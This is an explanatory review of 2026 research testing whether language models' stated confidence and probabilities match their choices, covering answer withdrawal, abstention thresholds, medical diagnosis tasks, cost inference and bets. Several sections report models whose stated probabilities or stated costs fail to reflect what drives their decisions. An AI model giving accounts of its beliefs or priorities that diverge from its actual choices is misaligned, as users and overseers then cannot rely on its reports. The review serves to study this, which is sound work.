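Kumaran's June 2026 experiment suggests that stated confidence is related to whether a model answers, even though the penalty experiment alone might give the opposite impression. Confidence predicted whether a model would withdraw an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Besides the four conversational models, Kumaran tested four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on four benchmarks. The reasoning models withdrew between 4% and 46% of their answers, depending on the model and benchmark, and always withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, confidence again predicted withdrawal better than it predicted correctness.

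Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well confidence ratings predicted withdrawal and correctness. For withdrawal, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen kept answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen withdrawn one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Averaged across all combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format, AUROC was 0.16 higher for withdrawal than for correctness.

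AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it can't show whether a model withdraws too few answers. Suppose a model rates its confidence in four answers at 95%, 80%, 60% and 30%, and withdraws only the last. The AUROC is a perfect 1 because every answer it kept has a higher rating than the one it withdrew. But if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 10, the model should have kept only the first. By its own ratings, the second answer loses 1.2 points on average and the third loses 3.4.

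Kumaran's experiment had no payoffs, so it couldn't test how low a model's confidence should be before it withdraws an answer. It did show that the prompt's wording can change the threshold models use. When Kumaran removed a cautionary sentence, models withdrew fewer answers overall, but confidence still predicted withdrawal better than correctness did.

Another of Pal and colleagues' tests also depends only on the order of a model's confidence levels. They told a model that its answer was wrong and checked whether it defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, the best of the seven models. The same two models usually bet against their own probabilities.

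In work from March 2026, Kumaran and colleagues tested the threshold directly by telling models to answer only if their confidence was above a given percentage, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds made GPT-4o abstain more, and so did lower confidence, but it combined the two badly. The required confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

1.8 × its confidence − 98

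with both in percent. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, this comes to 46%. It should have answered whenever the instruction required less than 80%, yet it abstained half of the time when the instruction required only 46%. (The confidence here is an adjusted output-layer probability from an earlier run, and not a number that the model wrote.) DeepSeek gave its confidence and the instruction almost equal weight, with a multiplier of 1.05 in place of GPT-4o's 1.8, while Gemma 3 27B's was 0.66.

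GPT-4o was too cautious in the March experiment, whereas the models in the penalty experiment were far too bold. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o could abstain by asking an all-knowing model for advice, which is more attractive than leaving a blank.

Gemma also shows that such a threshold can depend on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases. When the instruction required 100% confidence, 13 of them made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time, and the one chosen for the main experiment made it abstain every time. A flat abstention rate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use its confidence. Wang and colleagues tried two prompts, which is better than one but leaves most possible wordings untested.

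### Why the contract choices looked more rational

The experiments share few models. Barkan and colleagues tested some of the strongest models then available, with reasoning switched off. Pal and colleagues' results are mostly for older or smaller models, and Wang and colleagues mainly used cheaper versions such as GPT-5-mini. But model weakness alone can't explain the failures. Gemini 3 Flash, a recent model with good calibration on GPQA, still answered far too many questions when penalties were high, and two of the reasoning models did no better.

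Payoffs probably matter more. Barkan and colleagues never changed the penalty for a failed contract, so they couldn't observe whether models would respond to it. A model that always declined below 80%, whatever the stakes, would have looked approximately rational. Wang and colleagues set the correct threshold in advance and varied it from 9% to 99%, so a model that always used the same cutoff would have chosen wrongly at some penalties. Models in the penalty experiment followed the threshold quite well at penalties of 5 or less, because answering nearly everything is usually right when the penalty is small.

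The response format also favored agreement between decisions and stated probabilities in the contracts. The model decided right after giving its probability and before writing any code, and the prompt encouraged declining. In the penalty experiment, the prompt asked for an answer and a confidence rating together, so to abstain, a model had to withhold an answer it had just been asked for. In the betting experiment, the model gave its probability before it saw the price.

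Training may explain why models lean toward answering. Many benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold for answering is zero, so the best policy is to answer everything. Wang and colleagues suspect that leaderboards that score this way, along with current training methods, have left models insensitive to risk. Kumaran suggests that training may reward models for sounding suitably cautious or confident without tying that confidence to whether they are right.

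Evidence from inside one model fits a habit. Kumaran trained a simple classifier on Gemma 4 31B's internal activity just after it had answered, before it knew it could withdraw the answer. The classifier predicted later withdrawals with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. The activity also fell into two fairly distinct groups, and the smaller one held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that Gemma later withdrew. Gemma had apparently separated the answers it would keep from those it would withdraw before anyone mentioned the choice. Adding a penalty to this experiment after the model has answered would show whether it can change that division when the stakes change.

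## Medical diagnoses compared with stated probabilities and costs

In the quiz experiment, Wang and colleagues told each model the exact penalty for a wrong answer. Doctors rarely have such a number. Missing a case of heart disease is usually worse than sending a healthy person for a scan, but nobody can look up how many times worse. A model that suggests diagnoses still has to weigh one mistake against the other.

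Two 2026 studies by Yamin, Tang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research handle these unknown costs differently. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (February), since revised and renamed *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tests for conflicts between probabilities and diagnoses that no set of costs could explain. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May) uses the same tasks and models but tries to infer the costs from the choices.

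### Four diagnosis tasks

Two of the tasks use real health data. The structural heart disease task uses electrocardiogram records from more than 100,000 patient encounters at Columbia University Medical Center, and the diabetes and prediabetes task uses answers from a large US telephone survey. The other two tasks, on childhood fever and colic in crying babies, come from Bayesian networks that a pediatric expert built. A Bayesian network specifies which facts influence which others, with probabilities attached, so the researchers can calculate the correct probability of the condition for any combination of symptoms. They built similar networks from the heart disease and diabetes data.

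Each task has 200 cases. For heart disease, the researchers chose cases whose true probabilities were spread roughly evenly from 0% to 100%, so the sample has many more borderline patients than a normal clinic would see. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the conversational model Llama 4 Scout. All are now old. The two GPT-5 settings count as separate models, which makes 16 combinations of model and task.

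A model might read that a patient is a hospitalized man aged 50 to 69 with a particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram. In one conversation, it gives the probability that he has moderate or worse structural heart disease. In another, the researchers ask whether it can decide if he is likely to have the disease, and what it would say if it had to decide. If the model answers "No" to the first question, they record that it deferred. Otherwise, they record its second answer as diagnosing the disease or ruling it out.

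The standard version of this prompt doesn't mention treatment, further tests or the cost of a mistake. It also asks whether the disease is "likely", which matters when the researchers infer costs from the answers.

### Does the choice reveal something the number left out?

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 20 of them with it. If the 30% reflected all the information the model used, it had no basis for picking out the patients who were ill, so the disease should be about equally common among those 20 and the other 80. If instead 12 of the 20 (60%) turn out to be ill, compared with 18 of the 80 (about 23%), the model's choices reflect information about the patients that its stated probability left out.

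The stated probability in this example is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But it fails what Yamin and colleagues call a test of sufficiency. To pass, the action must be unrelated to whether the patient is ill among cases with the same stated probability.

This test works without knowing how the model weighs missed diagnoses against false alarms. The model may also be risk-averse or distort probabilities as prospect theory describes. None of this would help it distinguish between two patients to whom it gives the same probability. The researchers also allow for randomness in the choices, as long as it is unrelated to the patient. If the model fails the test, no chooser of this kind could have based those choices on the stated probabilities.

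All 16 combinations failed. After the researchers accounted for the stated probability, their estimate of the information shared between the action and the truth was clearly above zero in every case.

To measure how much the stated probabilities left out, the February version of the paper compared two statistical models that predicted the language model's choices. One used only the stated probability, and the other also used whether the patient was ill. Adding the patient's true condition improved the predictions by between 0% and 23%, with the largest improvement for DeepSeek-R1 on fever. For GPT-5, the improvement was smaller with more reasoning on all four tasks, averaging about 5% at high effort and 12% at minimal effort. So with more reasoning, GPT-5's stated probabilities captured more of the information reflected in its choices.

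The current version of the paper reverses the prediction, using the stated probability and the action to predict the true diagnosis, which is closer to what a user would want to know. Adding the action cut prediction error by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at high effort, and by about 15% for Llama, although several of the individual estimates could be zero. A doctor who already knew Llama's stated probability would therefore learn more about the patient from its recommendation.

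### How much weight can the 16 failures bear?

The two measurements in the February version, shared information and improvement in prediction, don't agree very well. Llama on infant crying had the largest estimate of shared information, at 0.42. Uncertainty about a choice among three options is limited, so an estimate that large means that knowing the truth should have improved predictions of Llama's choices by at least a quarter. The measured improvement was 0.6%, and could easily have been zero, so one of the two methods must be badly off for this pair. Prediction clearly improved for 12 of the 16 pairs, which seems a safer count than all 16.

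Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the patient's details could explain the failures. For example, a language model might be more willing to diagnose older patients at any given probability. When the statistical models were given all the evidence about the patient as well as the stated probability, the gain from adding the truth usually shrank, but it remained statistically significant for 12 pairs. The researchers take this remaining gain as a sign of inconsistency that the context doesn't explain.

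This conclusion doesn't follow, because the language model saw only the evidence and never the true diagnosis. Once an analysis fully accounts for the evidence, the diagnosis can't help predict what the language model did. Any remaining gain in prediction must come from a statistical model that hasn't learned everything it could from 200 cases per task. The main sufficiency test avoids this problem because it deliberately leaves out the evidence.

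Noise in the stated probabilities is a bigger worry. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, its answers typically had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose the model would usually put one patient at 40% and another at 20%, but happens to write 30% for both. In a separate conversation, it will probably be more likely to diagnose the first patient, who is also more likely to be ill. The model would then fail the sufficiency test, even if it has a sensible belief about each patient and reports it imprecisely.

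In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test on nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. They treat a model's reports as noisy measurements of a single belief. They found average violations below 5% for the most capable models.

Poor calibration can't explain the failures. The researchers adjusted each model's stated probabilities to match how often patients were ill, while keeping them in the same order, and all 16 combinations still failed. In 15 of them, the estimate of shared information went up. This kind of adjustment can't add information to the original probabilities, and it often loses some by merging neighboring probabilities into one.

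### Do choices shift steadily as the probability rises?

The other test concerns the direction in which choices move. As the probability of disease goes up, diagnosing it should become more attractive compared with ruling it out, because the benefit of a correct diagnosis becomes more likely and the harm of a false alarm less likely. In symbols, if u(a, ill) and u(a, healthy) are the values of taking action a when the patient is ill or healthy, the advantage of action a over action b is

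p × [u(a, ill) − u(b, ill)] + (1 − p) × [u(a, healthy) − u(b, healthy)]

This is a straight line in p, so it can rise or fall as p increases, but not both. A chooser with some randomness should pick an action more often as it becomes more attractive.

In February, the researchers grouped cases by stated probability and compared two actions at a time. For example, excluding patients for whom it defers, a model might diagnose 40% of the patients to whom it assigns a probability of about 20%, but only 15% of those to whom it assigns about 50%. The researchers count this as a violation if the difference is too large to be due to chance.

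GPT-5 at high effort had no violations on any task. The only violations in choices between diagnosing and ruling out were Llama's on diabetes, where half of the comparisons went the wrong way. All of the other violations involved deferring. On fever, for instance, 30% of the comparisons between deferring and ruling out went the wrong way for both GPT-5 at minimal effort and DeepSeek-R1.

Comparing two actions at a time assumes that the option to defer doesn't change the ratio of diagnoses to rule-outs. This could easily be wrong, since a model presumably defers on its hardest cases. But the models also said what they would decide if they had to, even when they deferred. Running the test on those answers would remove the need for the assumption, because there would be only two options.

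The revised paper instead examines all three actions together. It assigns each action a number d, the value of taking it when the patient is ill minus its value when the patient is healthy. Diagnosing should have a high d and ruling out a low one. As the probability of illness rises, actions with a high d become more attractive, so the average d of the chosen actions should rise.

Take d = 1 for diagnosing, 0 for deferring and −1 for ruling out, and suppose a model makes these choices:

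| Stated probability | Diagnoses | Defers | Rules out | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 10% | 10% | 20% | 70% | −0.6 |
| Around 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| Around 90% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.6 |

Deferrals go up and then down, but the average rises throughout, so the model passes. A computer, not the researchers, chooses the values of d. It searches for values that make the average rise or stay level, and reports a violation only if it finds none.

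Nine of the 16 combinations passed strictly, meaning the average rose every time the mix of choices changed. Six passed weakly, meaning the best available values left the average flat for some changes. Only the combination of Llama and fever violated the condition.

A weak pass can mean very little. For example, if a model never rules the disease out, the computer can assign the same d to diagnosing and deferring, and the average will stay flat no matter how erratically the model switches between them. The nine strict passes are better evidence. Together with the February results, they suggest that models' choices usually follow the order in which their stated probabilities rank patients, even though the probabilities don't capture everything the choices reflect.

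### Why a pass wouldn't prove that the belief is real

The tests used by Yamin and colleagues can rule out a stated probability as the belief behind a model's choices, but they can't confirm that it is. The paper explains why with an example similar to this one. A model gives a random number when asked for a probability and chooses its diagnoses by rolling a die. It passes the sufficiency test because its choices have no connection with the truth, and it passes the monotonicity test, at least weakly, because its mix of choices is the same at every stated probability.

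Even a model that makes a real attempt at diagnosis could pass both tests while acting on probabilities that differ from those it states. Suppose it always acts on the square of its stated probability, treating 60% as 36% and 90% as 81%. Both tests depend only on which patients share a stated probability and how the probabilities are ordered, and squaring changes neither. The model would pass, but a user who took its 60% at face value would expect it to diagnose many patients that it leaves undiagnosed.

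The tests don't require the model to prefer correct diagnoses either. A model that reliably diagnosed disease in patients it judged healthy and cleared those it judged ill would pass the revised monotonicity test, because some set of values makes that behavior rational. Such a model is unlikely in practice, but the test wouldn't flag it because the researchers assume nothing about costs.

A limited converse does hold. If a model meets both conditions, it's possible to construct a chooser that actually holds the stated probabilities and would produce exactly the same data. The stated probabilities are then a workable description of the model's behavior, which may be all a user needs, but they don't show what produced that behavior.

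### Do the numbers hold still?

A real belief about a patient shouldn't depend on how it will be scored. To test this, the February version of the paper compared the probabilities models usually gave with those they gave after being told that scoring would use squared error or absolute error.

Scoring by absolute error rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance is 60% expects an error of 0.48 from reporting 60%, but only 0.40 from reporting 100%. A forecaster who cared about the score would therefore report either 0% or 100%. The GPT-5 models and DeepSeek-R1 did not do this. Under this rule, their answers changed by about as much as they did between repeats of the same question. This suggests that their answers are stable, and it is further evidence that a scoring rule written in a prompt doesn't work as an incentive.

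Llama's answers moved by about 22 percentage points under either rule, even though squared error gives no reason to change an honest answer. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning moved their answers by 14 points for the two GPT-5 settings, 20 for DeepSeek-R1 and 27 for Llama.

The researchers also checked whether the probabilities agreed with each other. If a model gives a patient a 40% chance of being obese, and a 50% risk of diabetes if obese and 20% if not, its overall estimate of the diabetes risk should be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%. The models' estimates were usually much less consistent than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No one model was best throughout, and the models that did well on the tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well here. Making a model's probabilities agree with each other may therefore do little to make its choices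 follow from them.

### Estimating the cost of a mistake

The May study makes stronger assumptions and gets more specific answers. It assumes that a model behaves as if each outcome had a cost: one for a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient), one for a false negative (ruling out a disease that the patient has), and one for deferring. Correct answers cost nothing. For a patient with probability p of being ill, the expected losses are

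- diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false positive
- rule out: p × cost of a false negative
- defer: cost of deferring

Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of being ill, and the losses are 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for deferring. Diagnosing the disease has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so deferring is best. With these losses, the model should rule the disease out when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it when the probability is above 50%, and defer in between.

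Real choices don't follow such sharp boundaries, so Yamin and colleagues use a logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices that are partly random. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−expected loss), so actions with lower expected loss are more likely, but none is certain. For this patient, the probabilities are about 43% for deferring, 35% for diagnosing the disease and 21% for ruling it out.

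The researchers then work backwards from the probabilities and choices they have collected to find the three costs that make those choices most likely. If a model often defers at 30% and rarely at 60%, for example, they look for costs that would produce that pattern.

Choices reveal only the ratios of the costs, because raising every cost by the same factor has the same effect as reducing the randomness by that factor. If every cost in the example were ten times higher, the logit model would give an 88% probability of deferring for the same patient. It would give the same probability with the original costs and a tenth of the randomness. The researchers therefore report how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive (4 in the example) and the cost of deferring relative to a false positive (0.5).

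This analysis assumes that the stated probability is the model's belief, which the February study put in doubt. When the researchers added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10%, the estimated cost ratios changed by only 1% to 2.5%. Averaging five reports per patient changed them by less than 2%.

These checks deal with random errors, but a consistent bias could still badly distort estimates of how bad the model considers each mistake. Suppose a model switches from ruling out a disease to diagnosing it when its stated probability reaches 50%. If it acts on the probability it states, it treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. But if it acts on half that probability, it switches at 25%, and so treats a missed disease as three times as bad as a false alarm. Barkan and colleagues had the same difficulty with their contracts, where a model that looked risk-averse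 may simply have been discounting its own inflated estimates.

### What models say a mistake should cost

The researchers estimated the costs implied by a model's choices and compared them with the costs the model gave when asked. They scored each set of costs by how often the model's decision had the lowest expected loss under those costs, given the model's stated probability. The table also shows results when the decision prompt included a probability, with the costs re-estimated from the new choices.

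| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices | Inferred costs, own probability in the prompt | Inferred costs, true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 58% | 75% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24% | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% | 91% |

The costs that models reported matched their decisions poorly, especially for GPT-5 at minimal effort. Showing the model the particular patient before asking about costs didn't reliably help, raising Llama's score to 60% but cutting DeepSeek-R1's to 32%. Every model rated a missed disease as worse, relative to a false alarm, than its choices implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often can't accurately describe the costs behind their decisions.

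The comparison favors the inferred costs, because the researchers chose those costs to fit the same decisions that they then scored. The results by task are also less one-sided than the averages. On heart disease, GPT-5 at high effort scored 82% with its reported costs and 84% with the inferred ones. In three of the 16 combinations, including GPT-5 at high effort on infant crying, the reported costs did better. (This is possible because the logit model looks for costs that make the choices likely overall, which isn't quite the same as matching the most decisions.)

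Some of the high scores are also weak evidence of how a model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm. The researchers note that in some settings the models almost always deferred. When a model defers for nearly every patient, a low enough cost of deferring will match nearly all of its decisions. GPT-5 at minimal effort may be an example. On diabetes, the inferred costs matched 98.6% of its decisions and its reported costs matched none. Without the diabetes cases, its score for inferred costs would fall from 82% to about 77%, and its score for reported costs would rise from 24% to 32%.

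The biggest problem is the wording of the questions. The researchers describe the reported costs as the model's account of its own objectives, but they asked it what the relative costs "should be" in a system for supporting clinical decisions. To get its decisions, they asked a different question: whether a patient was likely to have the disease.

A sensible doctor could give answers that conflict this way. If she thinks missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she should act when the chance of disease is above 10%. But if a colleague asks whether a patient with a 15% chance is likely to have it, she'll say no. Someone who used that answer to infer how she weighs the two errors would conclude that she cares far less about missed diagnoses than she says. The models may also have been answering whether the disease was likely rather than whether to act on it.

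The comparison would be fairer if the model were asked whether to treat the patient or order a test, since that answer should depend on costs. Another fairer approach would be to have the model make a set of decisions and then ask what costs it had used. The experiment shows that users can't predict a model's answers from the costs it recommends, but it is weaker evidence that models can't describe their own priorities.

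### Telling the model what a mistake costs

A hospital that knows how it wants to weigh the two kinds of mistake can put the costs in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues tried this with several sets of costs and estimated new cost ratios from the resulting decisions.

They measured how far each ratio had moved from its starting point toward the instructed one, on a scale where every doubling counts the same. Suppose a model originally treated the two mistakes as equally bad, and the prompt said that a missed disease was four times as bad as the other mistake. If the model's new choices implied a ratio of 2, it would have moved halfway. A ratio of 4 would match the instruction, 8 would overshoot it, and one half would be a move in the wrong direction.

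The instructions moved most ratios in the right direction, but some moved only part of the way and others went too far. Of the four model configurations, GPT-5 at high effort most often landed close to the target, though it moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. GPT-5 at minimal effort moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and most often stopped short. Llama most often overshot, and DeepSeek-R1 most often moved the wrong way. Models were less successful at adjusting the balance between missed diseases and false alarms than the cost of deferring.

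The prompt may explain part of this. It defined the total loss as the cost of any misclassification plus the cost of deferring, and it required an answer even from a model that deferred. A careful reader could easily conclude that a model that defers incurs both costs. In the earlier example, deferring would then cost 0.5 plus the expected 0.7 from the forced answer, or 1.2, and would never be worth doing. The researchers assumed in their estimates that deferring costs only the 0.5. The prompt also asked whether the patient was "likely" to have the disease, which encourages a 50% threshold whatever the costs are.

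The scale also exaggerates some errors. When a model's original ratio is close to the instructed one, a tiny change can count as a large overshoot or a move in the wrong direction.

For a hospital, it matters more whether the instructions reduce the harm from mistakes. The researchers first predicted how much the total loss would fall if each model adopted the instructed costs perfectly and kept its stated probabilities. These predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56. When the researchers used the cost ratios each model actually adopted, the correlation rose to 0.91. They conclude that most of the shortfall came from models not fully adopting the costs. This is plausible, but the second set of predictions had an advantage, because the researchers had estimated those ratios from the same decisions whose effects they were predicting.

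Mentioning costs in the prompt that asked for a probability also changed the models' answers, even though a patient's chance of having heart disease doesn't depend on how bad it would be to miss it. The probabilities moved by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 9 to 11 points between repeats of the original question. The change was largest for Llama and DeepSeek-R1. For every model except Llama, the new probabilities also did worse on the sufficiency test, so the researchers kept the original ones for their main analysis.

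### Supplying a probability changes the costs too

Hospitals may also want to give a model better information, such as a risk estimate from a validated statistical tool. If the model still assigns the same loss to each outcome, the effect should be easy to predict by replacing its stated probability with the correct one and finding the action with the lowest expected loss.

Yamin and colleagues made this prediction and then put the true probability in the decision prompt. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26, so better probabilities, if anything, helped least in the cases where they should have helped most. When the researchers also allowed for a change in the model's costs, which they re-estimated from its new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75.

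The clearest change was that models deferred less when the prompt included a probability. They made more diagnoses, both positive and negative, as if the cost of deferring had risen. In the earlier example, raising that cost from 0.5 to 0.8 would change the best action for a patient at 30% from deferring to diagnosing, even though the probability stays the same.

The same thing happened when the number in the prompt was the model's own estimate from another conversation. The model had no new information about the patient, so the presence of the number must have affected its decision. The prompt said only that the probability "has been estimated", so a model could have mistaken its own guess for the output of a reliable tool. Also, since the first question was whether the model could make a decision, having a number was a good reason to answer yes. Labeling the number as the model's own rough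 guess would help show how much of the effect came from misplaced trust in the number.

GPT-5 at high effort made the best choice under the newly inferred costs for every patient when it could see its own stated probability, and for 75% of patients when it could not. Sun and colleagues found something similar when they left a small model's stated probability in the conversation, and Barkan and colleagues' contractors could always see theirs when they accepted or declined. A hospital that asks the model for a probability first will probably get decisions that follow from it more closely, but the model may also refer fewer patients for a second opinion.

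## One decision put as a threshold, a cost and a bet

Yamin and colleagues had to infer from a model's choices how it weighed a missed disease against a false alarm. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder instead stated the weights in the prompt, worded in three ways that should all lead to the same decision. They also asked enough questions about each case to check whether a single underlying estimate could explain all of a model's answers.

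### Sixteen questions about each case

The experiment has 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's details from a US health survey and decides whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a Werewolf game between language models and decides whether to vote out a particular player. Most players in Werewolf are trying to identify the werewolves hidden among them. In the third domain, social science, the model reads the materials of a survey experiment with two conditions, judges which one produced the higher average response, and decides which to test again.

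Three of the 16 questions about each case ask how likely the event is: as a number, on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. One of them mentions no payoffs. The remaining 12 form four matched sets of three, such as this one for a kidney patient:

- Threshold: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
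- Cost: failing to screen a patient who has the disease costs twice as much as screening one who doesn't.
- Bet: accepting wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, while declining pays nothing.

Suppose the model puts the chance of disease at p. Screening has an expected cost of 1 − p, from the chance of a false alarm, and not screening has an expected cost of 2p, from the chance of a miss. Screening therefore lowers the expected cost by 2p − (1 − p), which equals the bet's average payoff. This amount is positive when p is above one third, the figure given in the threshold version. At 25%, for example, screening has an expected cost of 0.75, not screening has an expected cost of 0.50, and the bet loses 0.25 on average, so a risk-neutral model should neither screen nor bet. The other three sets replace the 2 with 4, 9 and 19, which lowers the threshold to 20%,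 10% and 5%.

The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra, which wasn't the best model available even at the time. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced Terra in June as the mid-priced version, below the flagship Sol.

### One hidden number behind the answers

If a model has a belief about a patient, that belief should influence all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder turn this idea into a statistical model. It gives each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the belief, and assumes that the answers about that case have nothing else in common. The probability that the language model writes down is z plus some random error that averages out to zero. For each decision, the chance of acting depends on z:

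logit(chance of acting) = α + β × logit(z)

Here logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Each question has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. (This is a simple form of the monotonicity condition that Yamin and colleagues tested.)

The fitted threshold is the value of z at which the model acts half of the time. The logit of one half is zero, so at the threshold logit(z) = −α/β. The size of β determines how sharply the choice changes around the threshold. Suppose a question has β = 3 and α = 2.08. Then −α/β is about −0.69, the logit of one third, so the threshold is one third. The model acts 89% of the time when its belief is 50% and 11% of the time when its belief is 20%. With β = 1 and α = 0.69, the threshold is still one third, but the model acts 67% and 33% of the time at those same beliefs.

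The researchers fit these numbers on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They also tried giving each case a second hidden number and letting the chance of acting follow a more flexible curve. Neither change made a detectable difference to the predictions, so one hidden number per case seems to be enough for these tasks.

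### How well one number predicts the rest

In the main test, the researchers predicted all 13 decisions from the three likelihood answers, and then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. Concordance is the chance that the predictions correctly order two cases with different answers. Guessing gives 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones much lower.

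Like AUROC, concordance depends only on order, so a model that always demanded twice the instructed probability could still score well. A harder test deals with this. The researchers fitted a version of the formula that includes the instructed threshold τ:

logit(chance of acting) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

This time the researchers used the same α and β for every question, fitting them on two of the wordings and predicting choices under the third. For example, to predict a bet that wins 9 points, they set τ to 10% without seeing the model take or refuse any bets. In some tests, the domain was also new. For the most capable models, AUROC was close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in choices. For weaker models, predictions were considerably worse without examples of the model's behavior in the same setting.

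Asking a model 16 questions is impractical for most users, so Smolin and Wilder checked how much predictive power is lost by asking only for the probability. They compared how far above chance the predictions were with the stated probability alone and with all the answers. For example, if the concordance was 0.87 with the probability alone and 0.90 with all the answers, and chance is 0.5, the probability accounted for 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive power. The actual share was over 90% for the best models and much lower for the weak ones.

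Smolin and Wilder's result is the best evidence so far that a strong model's stated probability helps predict what it will choose, even in a separate conversation. In Pal and colleagues' betting experiment, the probability GPT-4o had stated earlier poorly predicted which side it would take. Better models may explain only part of this difference, because Pal and colleagues showed models a market price when they bet and Smolin and Wilder did not.

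### Why weaker models want better odds to bet

The weaker models' extra caution about bets had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether that caution is irrational. Risk aversion would justify it, because the cost and bet versions are equivalent only for a risk-neutral chooser. Declining the bet is safe. In the cost version, neither option is safe, but screening is less risky because it can cost at most 1, while failing to screen can cost 2. A risk-averse chooser should therefore be slower to bet and quicker to screen.

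Other explanations also predict caution about bets. A loss-averse chooser gives extra weight to the point it might lose, but this makes no difference in the cost version, where both mistakes are losses. A weak model might ignore the payoffs and accept any bet it will probably win. The table shows the probability each kind of chooser would require before acting. The last column is a bet Smolin and Wilder did not offer.

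| Chooser | Bet: win 2, lose 1 | Cost: a miss is twice as bad | Bet: win 1, lose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 33% | 33% | 80% |
| Risk-averse, each point worth half as much as the one before | 57% | 25% | 97% |
| Loss-averse, losses count double | 50% | 33% | 89% |
| Accepts any bet it will probably win | 50% | not applicable | 50% |

Every explanation predicts a higher threshold for the first bet, so finding one can't tell them apart. The cost version can help, since only the risk-averse chooser should screen at a lower probability than the threshold version requires. Smolin and Wilder's fitted thresholds allow this comparison. Their bets can't identify a chooser that ignores the payoffs, because every bet should be taken at a probability of one third or less. Adding the last bet would identify such a chooser, because it would accept that bet at any probability above 50%, while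 a chooser that dislikes risk or losses would want more than 80%.

The prompts also differ in more than their payoffs. The bet question asks whether the model would "recommend accepting this bet", which in the kidney domain means advising someone to gamble on whether a patient is ill. A model could be reluctant to do that whatever the odds. The bet also requires the model to work out the threshold itself, whereas the threshold question needs no calculation.

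Most of the gap seems more likely to come from a mistake than from a preference. Better reasoning should help a model convert odds into a threshold, but there is no obvious reason it should remove a real dislike of risk. Still, the stronger models were also trained differently, which could have changed their attitude to bets.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that it still makes some sense to say the weaker models have degrees of belief, because the models' choices under all three wordings varied with the same hidden number. But these models may not hold those beliefs as probabilities. A weak model might reliably treat one patient as more likely to be ill than another without treating a probability such as 30% consistently.

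### Beliefs that change during reasoning

The model reasoned before answering each of these questions, so its belief could differ from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment measures how much it differs. The experiment builds on a method that Macar, Bogdan and colleagues developed in *Thought Branches* (2025) to study what drives a model's decisions. Because any one passage of reasoning is only one of many the model could have written, they keep the reasoning up to some point, generate the rest many times, and see how the outcomes vary.

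Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five passages of reasoning about a case, without having to commit to a number, and gave five probabilities after each passage. Differences between the passages accounted for about half of the variance in the probabilities for a given case.

The probability question included an instruction to reason again before answering, so the other half isn't purely noise in the final number. The full effect of reasoning is probably more than half.

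This is a problem for experiments that ask for the belief and the choice in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues did. If a model's repeated answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half of that variance comes from the reasoning, then the belief itself has a standard deviation of about 7 points from one conversation to the next. Averaging many reports gives a good estimate of the model's typical belief about a patient, but not of its belief in the conversation where it chose. A model that typically says 36% could reasonably refuse a bet with a threshold of one third, because it might have reached 29% in that conversation.

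A single mismatch near the threshold is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency. The evidence is much stronger if a model typically states 60% and repeatedly declines the same bet. Tests for patterns across many cases are also less affected by variation in the model's reports, provided researchers average enough reports for each case.

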